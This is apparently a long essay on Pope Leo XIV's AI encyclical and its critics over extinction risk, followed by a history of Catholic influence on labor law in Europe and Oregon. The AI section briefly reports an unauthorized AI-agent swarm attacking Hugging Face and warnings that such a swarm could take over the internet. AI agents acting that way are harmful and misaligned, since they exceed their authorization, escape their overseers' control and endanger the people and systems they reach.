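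Häggström has more patience with Pope Leo than with secular scholars who dismiss AI because it only predicts words or multiplies matrices. A brain consists of particles that don't think, so having simple parts doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence. Leo can reply that a human being also has an immortal soul, which Häggström considers a mistaken but coherent position. Citing two separate analyses, Häggström also thinks it very likely that AI wrote large parts of the encyclical. This makes him uneasy because AI systems may have values that conflict with ours, which is also why he worries about superintelligence. He would rather they did not help write texts that could shape how humanity deals with them.

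The critics disagree about whether Leo's slower pace would help. In paragraph 107, Leo asks for politics "capable of slowing things down". Häggström calls the paragraph "good stuff", partly because it leaves room to pull the brakes. Mowshowitz thinks Leo would mostly slow the spread of AI through society, which he says "helps no one". He has a similar complaint about Leo's call for an international agreement to curb the technological arms race, which he argues should cover the most advanced AI systems. The objection is strong because preventing extinction requires limits on development. A government could make hospitals wait three years for a diagnostic tool while a nearby company trained a superintelligence.

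### Reasons for leaving it out

Popes write encyclicals to last, and Catholics still quote Leo XIII after 135 years. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 98 that "any statement regarding AI risks becoming quickly outdated". Before the encyclical appeared, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute predicted in Compact that the Vatican would avoid speaking too soon about superintelligence, in case later events contradicted it. Carlo Martinucci, a Catholic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the critics expected the wrong kind of document, since Leo XIV was writing about Catholic social teaching in a time shaped by AI. Martinucci still puts the chance of doom at 10%.

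This is a good reason to avoid forecasts, but a pope can state a principle without predicting anything. He could write that nobody should build a system that people cannot control, and that would still be true if superintelligence never arrived. Leo also included material that will date, such as his discussion of the water that AI systems use, one of the subjects that led Transformer to compare the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022.

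The Vatican can condemn a technology before it exists. In 1987 its doctrine department rejected human cloning, nine years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Writing in Compact, Jones cites cloning as a precedent and argues that Vatican documents, campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements together created a taboo that has largely held. The parallel with AI is imperfect because cloning a human promised little profit and no military advantage, and many secular institutions also opposed it.

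Another reply is that alarming predictions can backfire. A reader who disagreed with Transformer's review wrote that nobody knows whether AI progress will keep accelerating or flatten out, and that warnings which sound exaggerated could be counterproductive. Churches have particular reason to care because preachers have already lost credibility by finding the mark of the beast in bar codes and credit cards. But uncertainty about the pace of progress is a poor reason to plan only for the slow case. The risk of embarrassment also shrank during 2026, and by September a pope who repeated the AI industry's own warnings would no longer have looked eccentric. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that by then Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all publicly endorsed a slowdown.

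Leo's defenders could also say that people already suffering from AI have the first claim on the Church. A clerk who has lost her job to software needs help this month, and Catholic social teaching asks Christians to start with the poorest. But if Hubinger is right about the next ten years, extinction would kill the clerk and her children too. The dispute is therefore less about present and future people than about certain and uncertain harms. The clerk has already lost her job, but experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to kill her. It is reasonable to help her with the job loss first while still investigating the risk of extinction.

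Fear can also paralyze people. Someone who expects the end of the world may stop trying to prevent it, or may support anyone who promises safety. Public health researchers have found that frightening messages tend to work better when people also hear what they can do. A worker who fears for her wages can join a union, but it is much less obvious what a parishioner should do about superintelligence. The critics' answer is to press legislators for testing requirements and a treaty. This objection therefore supports pairing the warning with a demand, as Leo does with autonomous weapons.

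### What Catholic bodies had already said

Transformer cites *Antiqua et Nova* as proof that the Vatican "has done better before". *Antiqua et Nova* mentions AGI and superintelligence in two places and observes that "humanity is increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. In paragraph 101, it describes the fear of some AI researchers that the technology could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and says the danger "demands serious attention".

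In the next paragraph, the Vatican says that such theoretical risks deserve attention but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is how people with malicious intentions might misuse AI. It cites past atrocities as a clear warning and calls AI "an extension of human power". The Vatican had therefore considered existential risk by January 2025 and ranked it below misuse. It also came to the subject through weapons, reasoning that there is only a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. A researcher worried about loss of control would start with how ordinary commercial systems are trained, because those systems can become dangerous without weapons. Transformer is right that Leo discusses less than the Vatican did in 2025, but the earlier document supports the order of priority that the critics reject.

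The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrine department, discussed AGI in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), a text on transhumanism and posthumanism published before the encyclical. Writing in Compact, Jones calls it the first substantial mention of AGI in official Church teaching. That gives the text too much credit, since the commission only advises and the Vatican had already mentioned AGI.

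The theologians describe AGI as a future technology able to replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence". Their warning that it could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control" resembles the critics' argument, but it applies only if people have consciously weakened or abandoned some part of their own intelligence. They fear a gradual loss of control that people bring about through their own choices, by giving up judgment and then being unable to manage the results. This could happen without any AI resisting its developers, for example if a country let software run its courts, hospitals and power grid until no official remembered how to run them. The theologians leave open whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation".

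Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, has been more direct, writing in Transformer that "the development of superintelligence cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". Jones, in Compact, summarizes Benanti's view more strongly, as a refusal to proceed with superintelligence at all. A law based on Benanti's own wording could let a company proceed if it accepted inspectors, but a law based on Jones's summary would ban development entirely.

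In October 2025 Benanti and other religious figures signed a public statement on superintelligence organized by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to do so safely and there is democratic oversight, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*. Most of the prominent signers were secular, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Richard Branson. The demand closely resembles the red line in the Christian and Jewish statement issued in Rome that same month. Benanti's signature did not commit the Vatican or his order, but it shows that a friar with access to the Vatican could endorse a ban seven months before Leo published an encyclical that did not call for one.

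### Protestants and the warnings of September 2026

The American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had raised the subject earlier, in a May 2025 letter to President Donald Trump. They supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody can control. Scher and colleagues draw much the same distinction.

Far more Christians joined the discussion in September 2026, after several alarming events. In July a swarm of AI agents had, without authorization, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Then Hubinger gave his estimate, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Evangelicals Now, a British newspaper, describes loss of control as Amodei's main concern, ahead of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amodei warned that within a year a more capable swarm, about as badly aligned as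 July's, could take over the whole internet. In Britain, 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and seek an international ban.

The newspaper asked five Christian scientists and ministers about the prediction of extinction, and none endorsed it. John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, considered it "overblown" but had little doubt that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. The Vatican ranked the risks similarly in 2025. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, suspected the companies' motives because their sudden caution came when their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. That may be fair to some executives, but it doesn't apply well to researchers who gave the same warnings for years without owning shares.

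David Watts, a biophysicist, argued that superintelligence is not inevitable and could replace humanity only by means of robots, but his arguments offer weak reassurance. An AI that controlled the internet could do enormous harm without robots. Watts said that robots need electricity and that humanity lived without it for millennia, but the population then was far below 8 billion, and modern cities depend on electricity for water, food and medicine. He also expected rival groups of superintelligent robots to destroy one another, a war from which humans would have no obvious refuge.

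David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and Methodist minister at Durham University, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, both turned to the Tower of Babel. Wilkinson said that hype surrounds AI on both sides, from companies selling utopia to politicians and media fearful of Armageddon, and that "we need to tread carefully". Both use the story much as Leo does, as a warning about human pride. But God ends the project at Babel by scattering the builders, who never lose control of the tower. Five people chosen by one newspaper can't represent British evangelicals, but they show that Christians who know some science could hear the warnings and remain doubtful.

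Russell Moore, who led the Southern Baptists' policy arm in 2019, was more alarmed. In his *Christianity Today* article *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), he discusses leading AI executives' admission that their systems are almost beyond human control, and why nobody seems to care. Moore and Merrifield both distrust the executives, but Moore thinks they may be right.

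On 24 September the Religion Media Centre, a British charity that helps journalists cover religion, held a briefing on what religion could contribute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Future*, Bowring (2026) introduces the briefing with warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade through viruses or collapsing infrastructure. But the question he gives for the panel is what happens to our understanding of being human if machines can reason, create and make decisions. Religious thinkers have more to say about that than about how to test a model for dangerous behavior. Leo's critics think he spent too long on the same question.

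Strong language about AI does not always concern extinction. In the same month, the Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist John Lennox warned that technology meant to serve people can become a "very dangerous master". Klett's *AI could become a 'very dangerous master', warns John Lennox* also reports Lennox's fear that AI could help disconnect a generation from the Bible, a concern that belongs with harms to persons.

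### Leo XIV in the autumn of 2026

Leo addressed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences on the day of the British briefing, about three weeks after Hubinger's estimate became news. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026), he praised AI's promise for medicine, food and energy, then listed three groups of risks, which did not include extinction. The first group was surveillance, manipulation and discrimination, the second was cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons, and the third was the energy and water that AI systems consume. He cited paragraphs of the encyclical for each group before moving on to climate change.

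On 28 September, on the flight home from a visit to France, a reporter asked Pope Leo about catastrophic risk from AI and what the United States and China should do about it, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but he thought people should take the experts' concerns seriously and did not consider them "fake news" spread for financial or other benefit. The article also reports that around the same time, Trump told the UN General Assembly that fears about AI's danger to humanity were a "hoax".

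ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that Pope Leo also criticized those who "close our eyes to it". He said he had read that day that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had found a way to put guardrails into AI, and remarked that the same man opposed government regulation. He wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organizations to meet to discuss what is happening and "what could be down the road". Governments had taken a small step in this direction the previous week, when Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to explore a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

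Pope Leo said the Vatican was looking for ways to keep AI from ever being able to "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation", according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). The first phrase describes catastrophe, and the second comes close to describing loss of control. He was "relatively optimistic" that people could prevent both. He treated extinction as a real possibility that the Vatican was working to prevent, which he had not done in the encyclical.

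Leo's most direct statement about catastrophe, however, was an answer to a reporter, which has far less authority than an encyclical. A Catholic could disagree with it without disobeying Church teaching.

On 30 October Leo gave a prepared address to a Vatican meeting on the future of AI. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute jointly sponsored the meeting, which gave the Vatican's AI commission a chance to talk to outside experts. Catholic Culture quotes one of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the leading developers admit that, if they succeed in building superhuman machines, "there's a good chance that every human being will die". The academy's president replied more generally that scientists and the Church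 share the question of how to keep AI at the service of the human person and the common good.

Leo offered the experts five considerations. He said the future of AI is not predetermined, so people may guide, change or refuse its uses. He said machines are tools and should not have legal personality. He said humans must keep control of decisions about life, liberty and force, and urged states meeting in Geneva in November to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted the benefits of AI to reach those who need them most. He also said the world already knows many of the right principles but lacks institutions, especially international ones, that can apply them. News reports said he called this the "most urgent" challenge, but in the Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he calls it "perhaps" the most urgent.

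None of the five is about extinction, though Leo comes near it in the first, where he says that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control. Like the theologians of *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, he speaks of consequences escaping control, while Russell spoke of machines escaping it. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because a government that accepted Leo's preference would have good grounds to refuse permission for a superintelligence. The shared standards and independent oversight he asked for could also include the pre-release tests his critics want, though he did not specify them.

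Leo's position on what AI is did not change between May and October. He quoted paragraph 99, which his critics blame for the omission, to Russell and Tegmark themselves. He had also wanted oversight and an international agreement on the arms race since the encyclical. His new statement, made on the plane, was that AI could destroy humanity and that people must work to prevent it, but the Vatican had already taken that possibility seriously in 2025. This looks like a change of emphasis. If he had come to see extinction as the first priority, a room full of people who agreed would have been the natural place to say so, but he told them that institutions were perhaps the most urgent need.

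Leo made the September remark in answer to a reporter's question, which Trump's dismissal of the danger had made hard to avoid. When Leo addressed the Academy of Sciences, the warnings from Hubinger and Amodei were already public, but he did not include extinction in his list. His staff may have drafted that speech before the news broke. Nobody can know whether he would have raised the subject unasked.

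The October meeting probably has older causes. According to The Dialog, Leo told reporters that people from many fields had contacted the Vatican since the encyclical. He said the Vatican's AI commission began mainly to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City, but by then it was talking to outside scientists. The Future of Life Institute had organized the statement that Benanti signed in 2025, and before the encyclical appeared, one of its staff had publicly urged Leo to address superintelligence. The institute's persistence helps explain why Russell and Tegmark were at the Vatican on 30 October, but the institute had not yet persuaded the pope to adopt their order of priorities.

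## Whether Catholic teaching shaped European labor law

Leo XIV supports his trust in institutions with a historical argument. In paragraph 155 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that the bodies that grew from *Rerum Novarum* "contributed decisively" to better labor law. The Vatican (2006) had made much the same claim in its *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*. The *Compendium* says, without giving evidence, that *Rerum Novarum* encouraged Catholics to found unions, cooperatives, rural banks and study groups, and that these then gave "great momentum" to laws protecting workers.

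Both texts credit Catholic organizations, which is more plausible than crediting a letter. The organizations' contribution was decisive only if, without them, Europe's labor laws would have come later, protected workers less or taken a different form. The historical evidence is much stronger for a difference in form than for a delay or weaker protection.

### What Leo XIII taught in 1891

Leo XIII, in *Rerum Novarum*, blamed the misery of industrial workers partly on "the greed of unchecked competition". The old guilds had disappeared and nothing had replaced them, so each worker faced his employer alone. But Leo rejected the socialist remedy of common ownership. He argued that a worker who saves his wages and buys a field has only changed the form of his wages, so a state that takes the field robs him. Leo made private property the first principle of any effort to help the poor, and wanted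 the law to help as many people as possible become owners.

Leo XIII argued against the view that any wage is fair if both sides agree to it. He wrote that labor is personal, because a man's strength belongs to him, and also necessary, because a poor man has no other way to stay alive. If labor were only personal, he could sell it for any price. Because it is also necessary, someone who accepts too little because the alternative is worse is a victim of injustice, even though he agreed to the wage. Leo held that wages must at least support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner". This is the origin of the Catholic demand for a living wage, although Leo left it unclear whether the minimum had to cover a wife and children.

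Leo thought the state should step in when a class of people suffers a harm that nothing else can prevent, and should do no more than the remedy requires. He preferred to leave wages and hours to workers' associations or joint boards, and involve the state only if necessary. He wanted Sundays free for worship, shorter hours for miners, and no factory work for children until they had developed in body and mind. He gave no figures, so Catholic legislators could cite the same paragraph in support of an eleven-hour day or an eight-hour day.

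Leo was firmer about unions. He held that people have a natural right to form associations, and that a state that forbids them all contradicts the reason for its own existence. He suspected that secret leaders with unchristian principles ran many of the existing unions, and he urged Catholic workers to form their own. This advice probably had more effect than his teaching on wages, because the new unions had members, dues and eventually votes.

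### What Pius XI changed in 1931

Pius XI (1931) made several of Leo XIII's teachings more specific in *Quadragesimo Anno*, issued forty years after *Rerum Novarum*. He wanted every adult workingman to earn enough to support a family, and mothers to work mainly in or near the home. He warned that wages that are too high or too low can cause unemployment, and he recommended giving workers a share in ownership, management or profits. He also gave subsidiarity its classic wording and called any breach of it an injustice.

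Pius's most ambitious proposal was to replace class conflict with self-governing bodies in which the employers and workers of each industry would cooperate. Mussolini's Italy already had a system that looked similar, with official syndicates and a ban on strikes. Pius listed the repression of socialist organizations among its advantages, but he also reported fears that the state was replacing free activity. Catholic influence on labor law did not always leave workers freer. In 1934 the Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss invoked the encyclical when he imposed an authoritarian constitution based on occupational groups.

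Pius XI also claimed a good deal of credit for the Church. He admitted that some governments had protected workers before 1891, but he thought the encyclical had pushed rulers toward a fuller social policy. He also wrote that priests had often proposed the new laws in parliament. He was hardly neutral, since he was praising a predecessor, but his point about priests is easy to check and true of several countries. Willem Nolens, a priest, led the Catholic group in the Dutch lower house for about twenty years.

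### From a letter to a law

When Catholic teaching shaped labor law, it usually did so through organizations. Priests and lay Catholics founded workers' leagues and unions, whose members voted for a Catholic party. The party joined a government, and one of its ministers introduced a bill. Few churches today have such unions or parties, which limits any comparison with AI.

Some Catholics were pressing for labor laws before Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical. German Catholics founded the Centre Party in 1870, and in 1877 one of its deputies, Ferdinand von Galen, asked the Reichstag for laws to protect workers. He was following the ideas of his uncle Wilhelm von Ketteler, the bishop of Mainz. Leo praised Catholics who were already organizing workers, and his approval helped them against Catholic employers and bishops who thought unions were socialist.

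The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Rise of Christian Democracy in Europe* (1996), traces most of the parties to liberal governments' attacks on Church schools and privileges. Bishops organized lay Catholics to resist, and politicians then turned these networks into parties that the bishops had not wanted and could not fully control. In his account, the encyclical gave the parties a message for workers but did not create them.

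Lay Catholics sometimes went further than the pope. In 1949 a congress of German Catholics in Bochum declared that workers had a natural right to share in running their companies, and Pius XII rejected the idea the next year. In 1951 West Germany gave workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies, after the unions threatened to strike. Historians can reasonably count this change as Catholic influence, but not as obedience to papal teaching.

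### The Dutch Labor Act of 1919

The Netherlands is a good place to test Leo XIV's claim because a Catholic minister, Piet Aalberse, wrote the country's first law limiting the working day of adult men. Aalberse was a lawyer who had edited a Catholic social weekly and spent years spreading the ideas of *Rerum Novarum*.

Dutch labor law predates the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. *Arbeidswet een overbodige luxe?* ("Labor Act an unnecessary luxury?"; Heerma van Voss, Heerma van Voss and Karsten, 1984) begins the law's history in 1874, with a weak ban on work by children under twelve. In 1887 a smith named Willem Ansing told a parliamentary inquiry about a boy who worked the bellows from five in the morning until ten at night, and who once arrived with a bump on his head because he had walked into a bridge half asleep. Parliament responded in 1889 by limiting the working day to eleven hours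 for women and for anyone under sixteen.

Catholics and socialists then competed over men's working hours. In 1909 the lower house rejected a motion by the socialist Jan Schaper for a ten-hour day and passed one by Aalberse for the same limit, with exceptions and a transition period. The government did not act on it. In 1911 Schaper introduced a bill for a ten-hour day that would fall to eight hours after eight years, but the bill was still awaiting debate in 1918.

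The election of 1918 was the first in which all Dutch men could vote, according to *Piet Aalberse* (2022), a student thesis. It brought in the country's first Catholic prime minister, who made Aalberse the first minister of labor. According to Heerma van Voss and colleagues, Aalberse had decided when he took the job to seek a general law on working hours, but the government's published program did not include it. In November 1918, with revolution spreading in Germany, the socialist leader Pieter Jelles Troelstra announced that the Netherlands was next. He was wrong, but he had frightened the middle classes, and the government promised an eight-hour day. Most people took the promise for a concession to prevent a revolution.

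Aalberse's earlier decision is evidence that he would have introduced some bill without the scare, but it is much less clear that it would have set an eight-hour day. In a motion nine years earlier, he had proposed ten hours, and Leo XIII had not specified a number, whereas socialists had been marching for eight hours every May Day since 1890.

The lower house passed the act on 11 July 1919 with only the revolutionary socialists against, according to DBNL's *Tweede Kamer akkoord met acht-urendag* ("Lower house agrees to eight-hour day"). The act set an eight-hour day and a 45-hour week for factories. The socialist deputy Jan Oudegeest said history would know it as Aalberse's act, but with the subtitle "by order of" the socialist party and its unions. After the vote, Aalberse's colleagues congratulated him, and the socialists stood and sang the Eight-Hour March.

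Catholic teaching is easier to find in the reasons given for the act than in the working hours it set. Aalberse told parliament that shorter hours were mainly meant to let workers spend more time with their families, educate themselves and take part in associations, and only secondarily to protect their health. In 1931 the Dutch Supreme Court used the same reasoning when it held that the act did more than protect workers from exhaustion. By then, Aalberse's religious ideas had affected how judges read the law, though socialists also wanted workers to have free time, which they hoped would be used for union meetings.

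The act soon became weaker. The International Labour Office's *Hours of Labour in Industry* (1923) records that it took effect in October 1920, and that in June 1922 the limits rose to eight and a half hours a day and 48 a week. By November 1923 the rules on hours applied only to factories, workshops and young people in offices. The act excluded farm laborers and domestic servants. Farm laborers did not get their own law until 1955, Heerma van Voss and colleagues found, and by the end of the 1920s the act covered 30% of working men but only 19% of working women.

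Aalberse had started with industry partly for technical reasons, but also because the labor movement was strongest there and would have resisted a delay. If he had put the weakest workers first, housemaids would have come before metalworkers, so the order he chose fits workers' bargaining power better than it fits Catholic teaching.

### A priest at the German labor ministry

The evidence from Germany supports Leo XIV somewhat better. Heinrich Brauns, a priest and Centre Party politician, was minister of labor from June 1920 to June 1928, serving in 13 cabinets by EconBiz's count. Few European ministers had as long to put Catholic social teaching into practice.

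The main achievement of his term was the unemployment insurance law of July 1927, which gave Germans a legal right to benefits. German History in Documents and Images' *Reichstag Debate on the Unemployment Insurance Act* notes that the government that passed it included none of the parties that traditionally represented the unions. Socialist ministers therefore can't take credit for this law, though they can for many others of the period. But the unions had demanded unemployment insurance for years, and some unions and towns already ran their own funds. Deutschlandmuseum's *State unemployment insurance* also points to the economic boom of the mid-1920s, which made such a law easier to afford.

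Brauns also loosened labor law. In December 1923, during the economic crisis that followed hyperinflation, his ministry issued a decree that let many employers return to a ten-hour day. Brauns was a priest who firmly believed in the dignity of work, but he still had to deal with employers, coalition partners and an empty treasury. A socialist minister might have done the same under that pressure, or might have resigned.

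### The International Labour Organization

Pius XI thought the labor principles agreed after the First World War matched Leo XIII's so closely that statesmen seemed to have copied his. The Treaty of Versailles, which created the International Labour Organization (ILO), lists nine principles. Four are close to Leo's encyclical: the right to form associations, a wage adequate for a reasonable life, a weekly day of rest, and the abolition of child labor. The treaty's eight-hour day is not in the encyclical, and its call for equal pay for women conflicts with Leo's view that nature fits women for work at home.

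The similarity is weak evidence of copying because unions had made most of the same demands. Samuel Gompers, the American union leader, chaired the commission that drafted the labor clauses, and the Holy See had no seat at the peace conference. The ILO's first director, the French socialist Albert Thomas, wanted Catholic support, and in 1926 he appointed a Jesuit to his staff to maintain contact with the Church. Thomas evidently thought Catholic organizations could help get ILO conventions ratified, which is a more modest role than inspiring them.

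### Bismarck, socialism and war

Governments had begun to protect workers before the encyclical, without prompting from the Church. Switzerland, which was mostly Protestant, limited the factory day to eleven hours in 1877, even for men. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced insurance for sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. He was a Protestant who had spent the 1870s persecuting the Catholic Church, and his main aim was to draw workers away from socialism. The encyclical therefore cannot be the origin of European social policy, though it may have influenced later laws.

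Competition from socialists explains more, and it overlaps with the Catholic explanation. Leo XIII wrote his encyclical partly because socialists were winning over Catholic workers, and Pius XI admitted in 1931 that socialist and communist unions still had more members than Catholic ones. The Catholic unions may have weakened labor by dividing it, although they also organized devout workers who would never have joined a socialist union. If socialist pressure produced the encyclical, and the encyclical produced the Catholic unions, then both movements contributed to the laws that followed, but the Catholic contribution was a response to the socialists.

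The Catholic party governed Belgium alone from 1884 to 1914. It passed a Sunday rest law in 1905, in line with *Rerum Novarum*, but no general limit on men's hours. A coalition that included socialists passed the eight-hour day in 1921, after the war and after all men had gained an equal vote. Belgian Catholics do not seem to have opposed labor law on principle, but they moved slowly without a strong rival in government.

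War and revolution best explain the timing. Between November 1918 and the end of 1919, Germany, France, Spain and Sweden all adopted the eight-hour day. Germany had a socialist government, France was led by the anticlerical Georges Clemenceau, and Sweden was Lutheran. In *Reforming to Survive* (2023), Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen compared many countries and found that governments facing a more credible threat of revolution after 1917 made larger cuts to working hours and expanded social policy more. The Netherlands would very likely have passed an eight-hour law at about the same time under a liberal or socialist minister.

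Catholic consent still mattered because the Catholic party, the largest in the Dutch lower house with 30 of its 100 seats, could have delayed the bill or removed its substance. Thirty years of Catholic teaching that the state may limit a man's working day made either much less likely. That teaching made a real contribution, but "decisively" overstates it.

### What comparative research finds

Political scientists have found a clearer Catholic effect on the kind of welfare state that countries built after 1945. Kees van Kersbergen argued in *Social Capitalism* (1995) that Christian democratic parties had their own project and were not merely copying the socialists. They spent heavily on benefits but tied them to a person's occupation and past earnings, so a clerk and a laborer kept their relative positions when they were sick or old. They sent money to families through the male breadwinner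 and left many services to churches and charities. Evelyne Huber, Charles Ragin and John Stephens reached a compatible result in a 1993 statistical study of rich democracies, which associated strong Christian democratic parties with high spending on cash benefits and strong social democratic parties with a larger role for the state in general.

This pattern fits the encyclicals well, because the popes who wrote them defended property, rejected class conflict and wanted smaller bodies to do what they could. But the studies measure how many votes or seats a party won, not whether its politicians followed papal teaching. A party that needed support from both workers and employers might have chosen the same compromises even if its politicians had never read Leo XIII.

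Philip Manow and van Kersbergen develop that possibility in *Religion, Class Coalitions, and Welfare States* (2009). In Scandinavia the Lutheran churches were part of the state and had little reason to fight it, so no large religious party formed. Social democrats there allied with farmers' parties and created benefits that covered everyone. On the continent, conflict between church and state had produced religious parties with members from every class, and social democrats had to bargain with them. In this explanation, doctrine matters less than past conflicts over Church power and which parties could form coalitions.

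Some evidence isolates religion from party politics. Christoph Basten and Frank Betz (2013) compared neighboring districts in western Switzerland, some of which had become Protestant in the sixteenth century because of where a political border fell. In modern referendums, support for more leisure, such as shorter working hours, was about 14 percentage points lower in the historically Protestant districts than in the Catholic ones, and support for redistribution was about five points lower. Catholic culture therefore probably makes voters more likely to support limits on work. Because the religious split is more than three centuries older than *Rerum Novarum*, the study can't show that the encyclical had any further effect.

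### The cost to women's employment

This system also disadvantaged women. Pius XI had called it an "intolerable abuse" when a father's low wage forced a mother to take a job outside the home. Catholic politicians could act on this by raising men's wages and family allowances or by keeping wives out of paid work, and some tried the second. In 1937 Carl Romme, the Catholic minister of social affairs in the Netherlands, prepared a bill to ban most married women from paid employment. Women's organizations protested, and it never became law. In West Germany, under a Christian Democratic government, the 1957 revision of the civil code let a wife take a job only if it was compatible with her family duties.

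After the Second World War, Christian democratic governments paid for few nurseries, and their tax and benefit rules often favored couples with one earner. Around 1970, roughly 30% of Dutch women of working age were in the labor force, compared with about 60% in Sweden. Catholic parties were only partly responsible for the gap, since Dutch Calvinists had the same ideal of the family and a labor shortage in Sweden drew women into jobs.

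France shows that a country can have many Catholics without having a strong Catholic party. In *Working Mothers and the Welfare State* (2006), Kimberly Morgan describes how secular French republicans built public nursery schools, largely to take young children's education away from the Church. The schools later made it much easier for French women to work, although that was not why the republicans built them. A West German mother who stayed at home while her children were young usually had fewer public childcare places available than a French mother when she wanted a job. If she divorced before the reform of 1977, she could reach old age with hardly any pension of her own.

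## Whether churches and synagogues shaped American labor law

The United States never had a Catholic party or a priest as minister of labor, so American clergy had to work through campaigns that other people had often started. Religious leaders joined the campaigns for a minimum wage and against the twelve-hour day in steel, and had a good deal of help in both. The first took more than thirty years to produce a national law, and the second succeeded in 1923 without any law.

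### John Ryan and the living wage

John A. Ryan, a Catholic priest, published his doctoral thesis as *A Living Wage* in 1906. Pope Leo XIII had preferred to keep the state out of wage setting where possible, but Ryan argued that American employers would pay less than workers could live on unless the state set a minimum. He wrote model minimum wage bills for Minnesota and Wisconsin, testified for both, and had students and colleagues working for bills in Oregon and Ohio.

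In *Strange Bedfellows*, the economist Hammond (2010) calls Ryan's influence on the movement "considerable" and points out that his reasons had little in common with those of his allies. Secular economists argued mostly from efficiency. Sidney Webb, a British socialist, thought an employer who paid a girl less than it cost to support her was taking a subsidy from her parents, and that a legal minimum would push employers to hire the most capable workers. He also wrote that unregulated competition allowed "degenerate forms" to flourish. Ryan held that a worker has a claim to a decent wage because she is made in God's image, however capable she is. Ryan and Webb could have voted for the same bill, so the text of a minimum wage law is poor evidence of whose ideas produced it.

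The method wasn't Catholic. Florence Kelley led the National Consumers' League, which organized shoppers to improve conditions for the people who made and sold what they bought. *Minimum-Wage Laws* (Kelley, 1912) traces the campaign to wage boards in the Australian state of Victoria and to a 1908 conference in Geneva, where consumers' leagues agreed to press for such boards at home. The New York league had tried for twenty years to persuade shops to pay experienced women clerks six dollars a week, and had given up. Kelley mentions no clergy, although she and Ryan campaigned together.

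Massachusetts passed the first American minimum wage law in 1912. Its commission could do little to employers who paid less than the minimum except publish their names in newspapers. A newspaper that refused to print the notice faced a larger fine than any the law imposed on employers.

### Oregon in 1913

Oregon's law, passed the next year, was the first that employers had to obey, and Catholics worked on nearly every stage of it. Edwin O'Hara, a Portland priest who had studied under Ryan, chaired the committee that surveyed women's wages for the state's Consumers' League. He also wrote the appendix on legislation in the league's report (Consumers' League of Oregon, 1913). Caroline Gleason ran the survey. According to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Caroline Gleason (1886-1962)*, she was working for the Catholic Women's League in Portland when the Consumers' League asked her to organize a staff,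 and she later became a nun.

The investigators asked women in factories, shops and offices what they earned and spent. They estimated that a decent living cost ten dollars a week and found that most self-supporting women earned considerably less, according to the Oregon History Project's *Social Welfare Survey*. Employers had often claimed that women worked for pin money, and the survey gave legislators figures to answer them. The League submitted the survey with a bill it had drafted. The senate passed the bill unanimously, and only three house members voted against it.

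The governor then appointed O'Hara to chair the new Industrial Welfare Commission, with Gleason as its secretary. For each industry, the commission called conferences of employers, workers and members of the public, held a hearing and issued an order. Anyone who violated an order risked a fine of up to $100 and three months in the county jail, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Oregon Industrial Welfare Commission*. In the shops that federal investigators studied, the share of girls under 18 earning less than six dollars a week fell from 26% to under 1%. But even after the commission raised its rates in 1916, no rate reached the ten dollars listed as necessary in its chairman's survey, according to the Oregon History Project's *Industrial Welfare Commission Order No. 22*.

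Oregon would probably have passed a minimum wage law soon without O'Hara and Gleason. At least seven other states passed one in 1913, including Utah, where few people were Catholic. The League belonged to a national organization with a ready-made program, and Millie Trumbull, a child labor reformer, lobbied beside the two Catholics. The governors of the Portland Commercial Club also endorsed the idea early, and O'Hara told employers that a legal minimum would stop less scrupulous competitors from undercutting them. The Catholic contribution is clearest in the quality of the work, because O'Hara and Gleason supplied the evidence for the law and then ran the agency that enforced it.

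### The courts and the Depression

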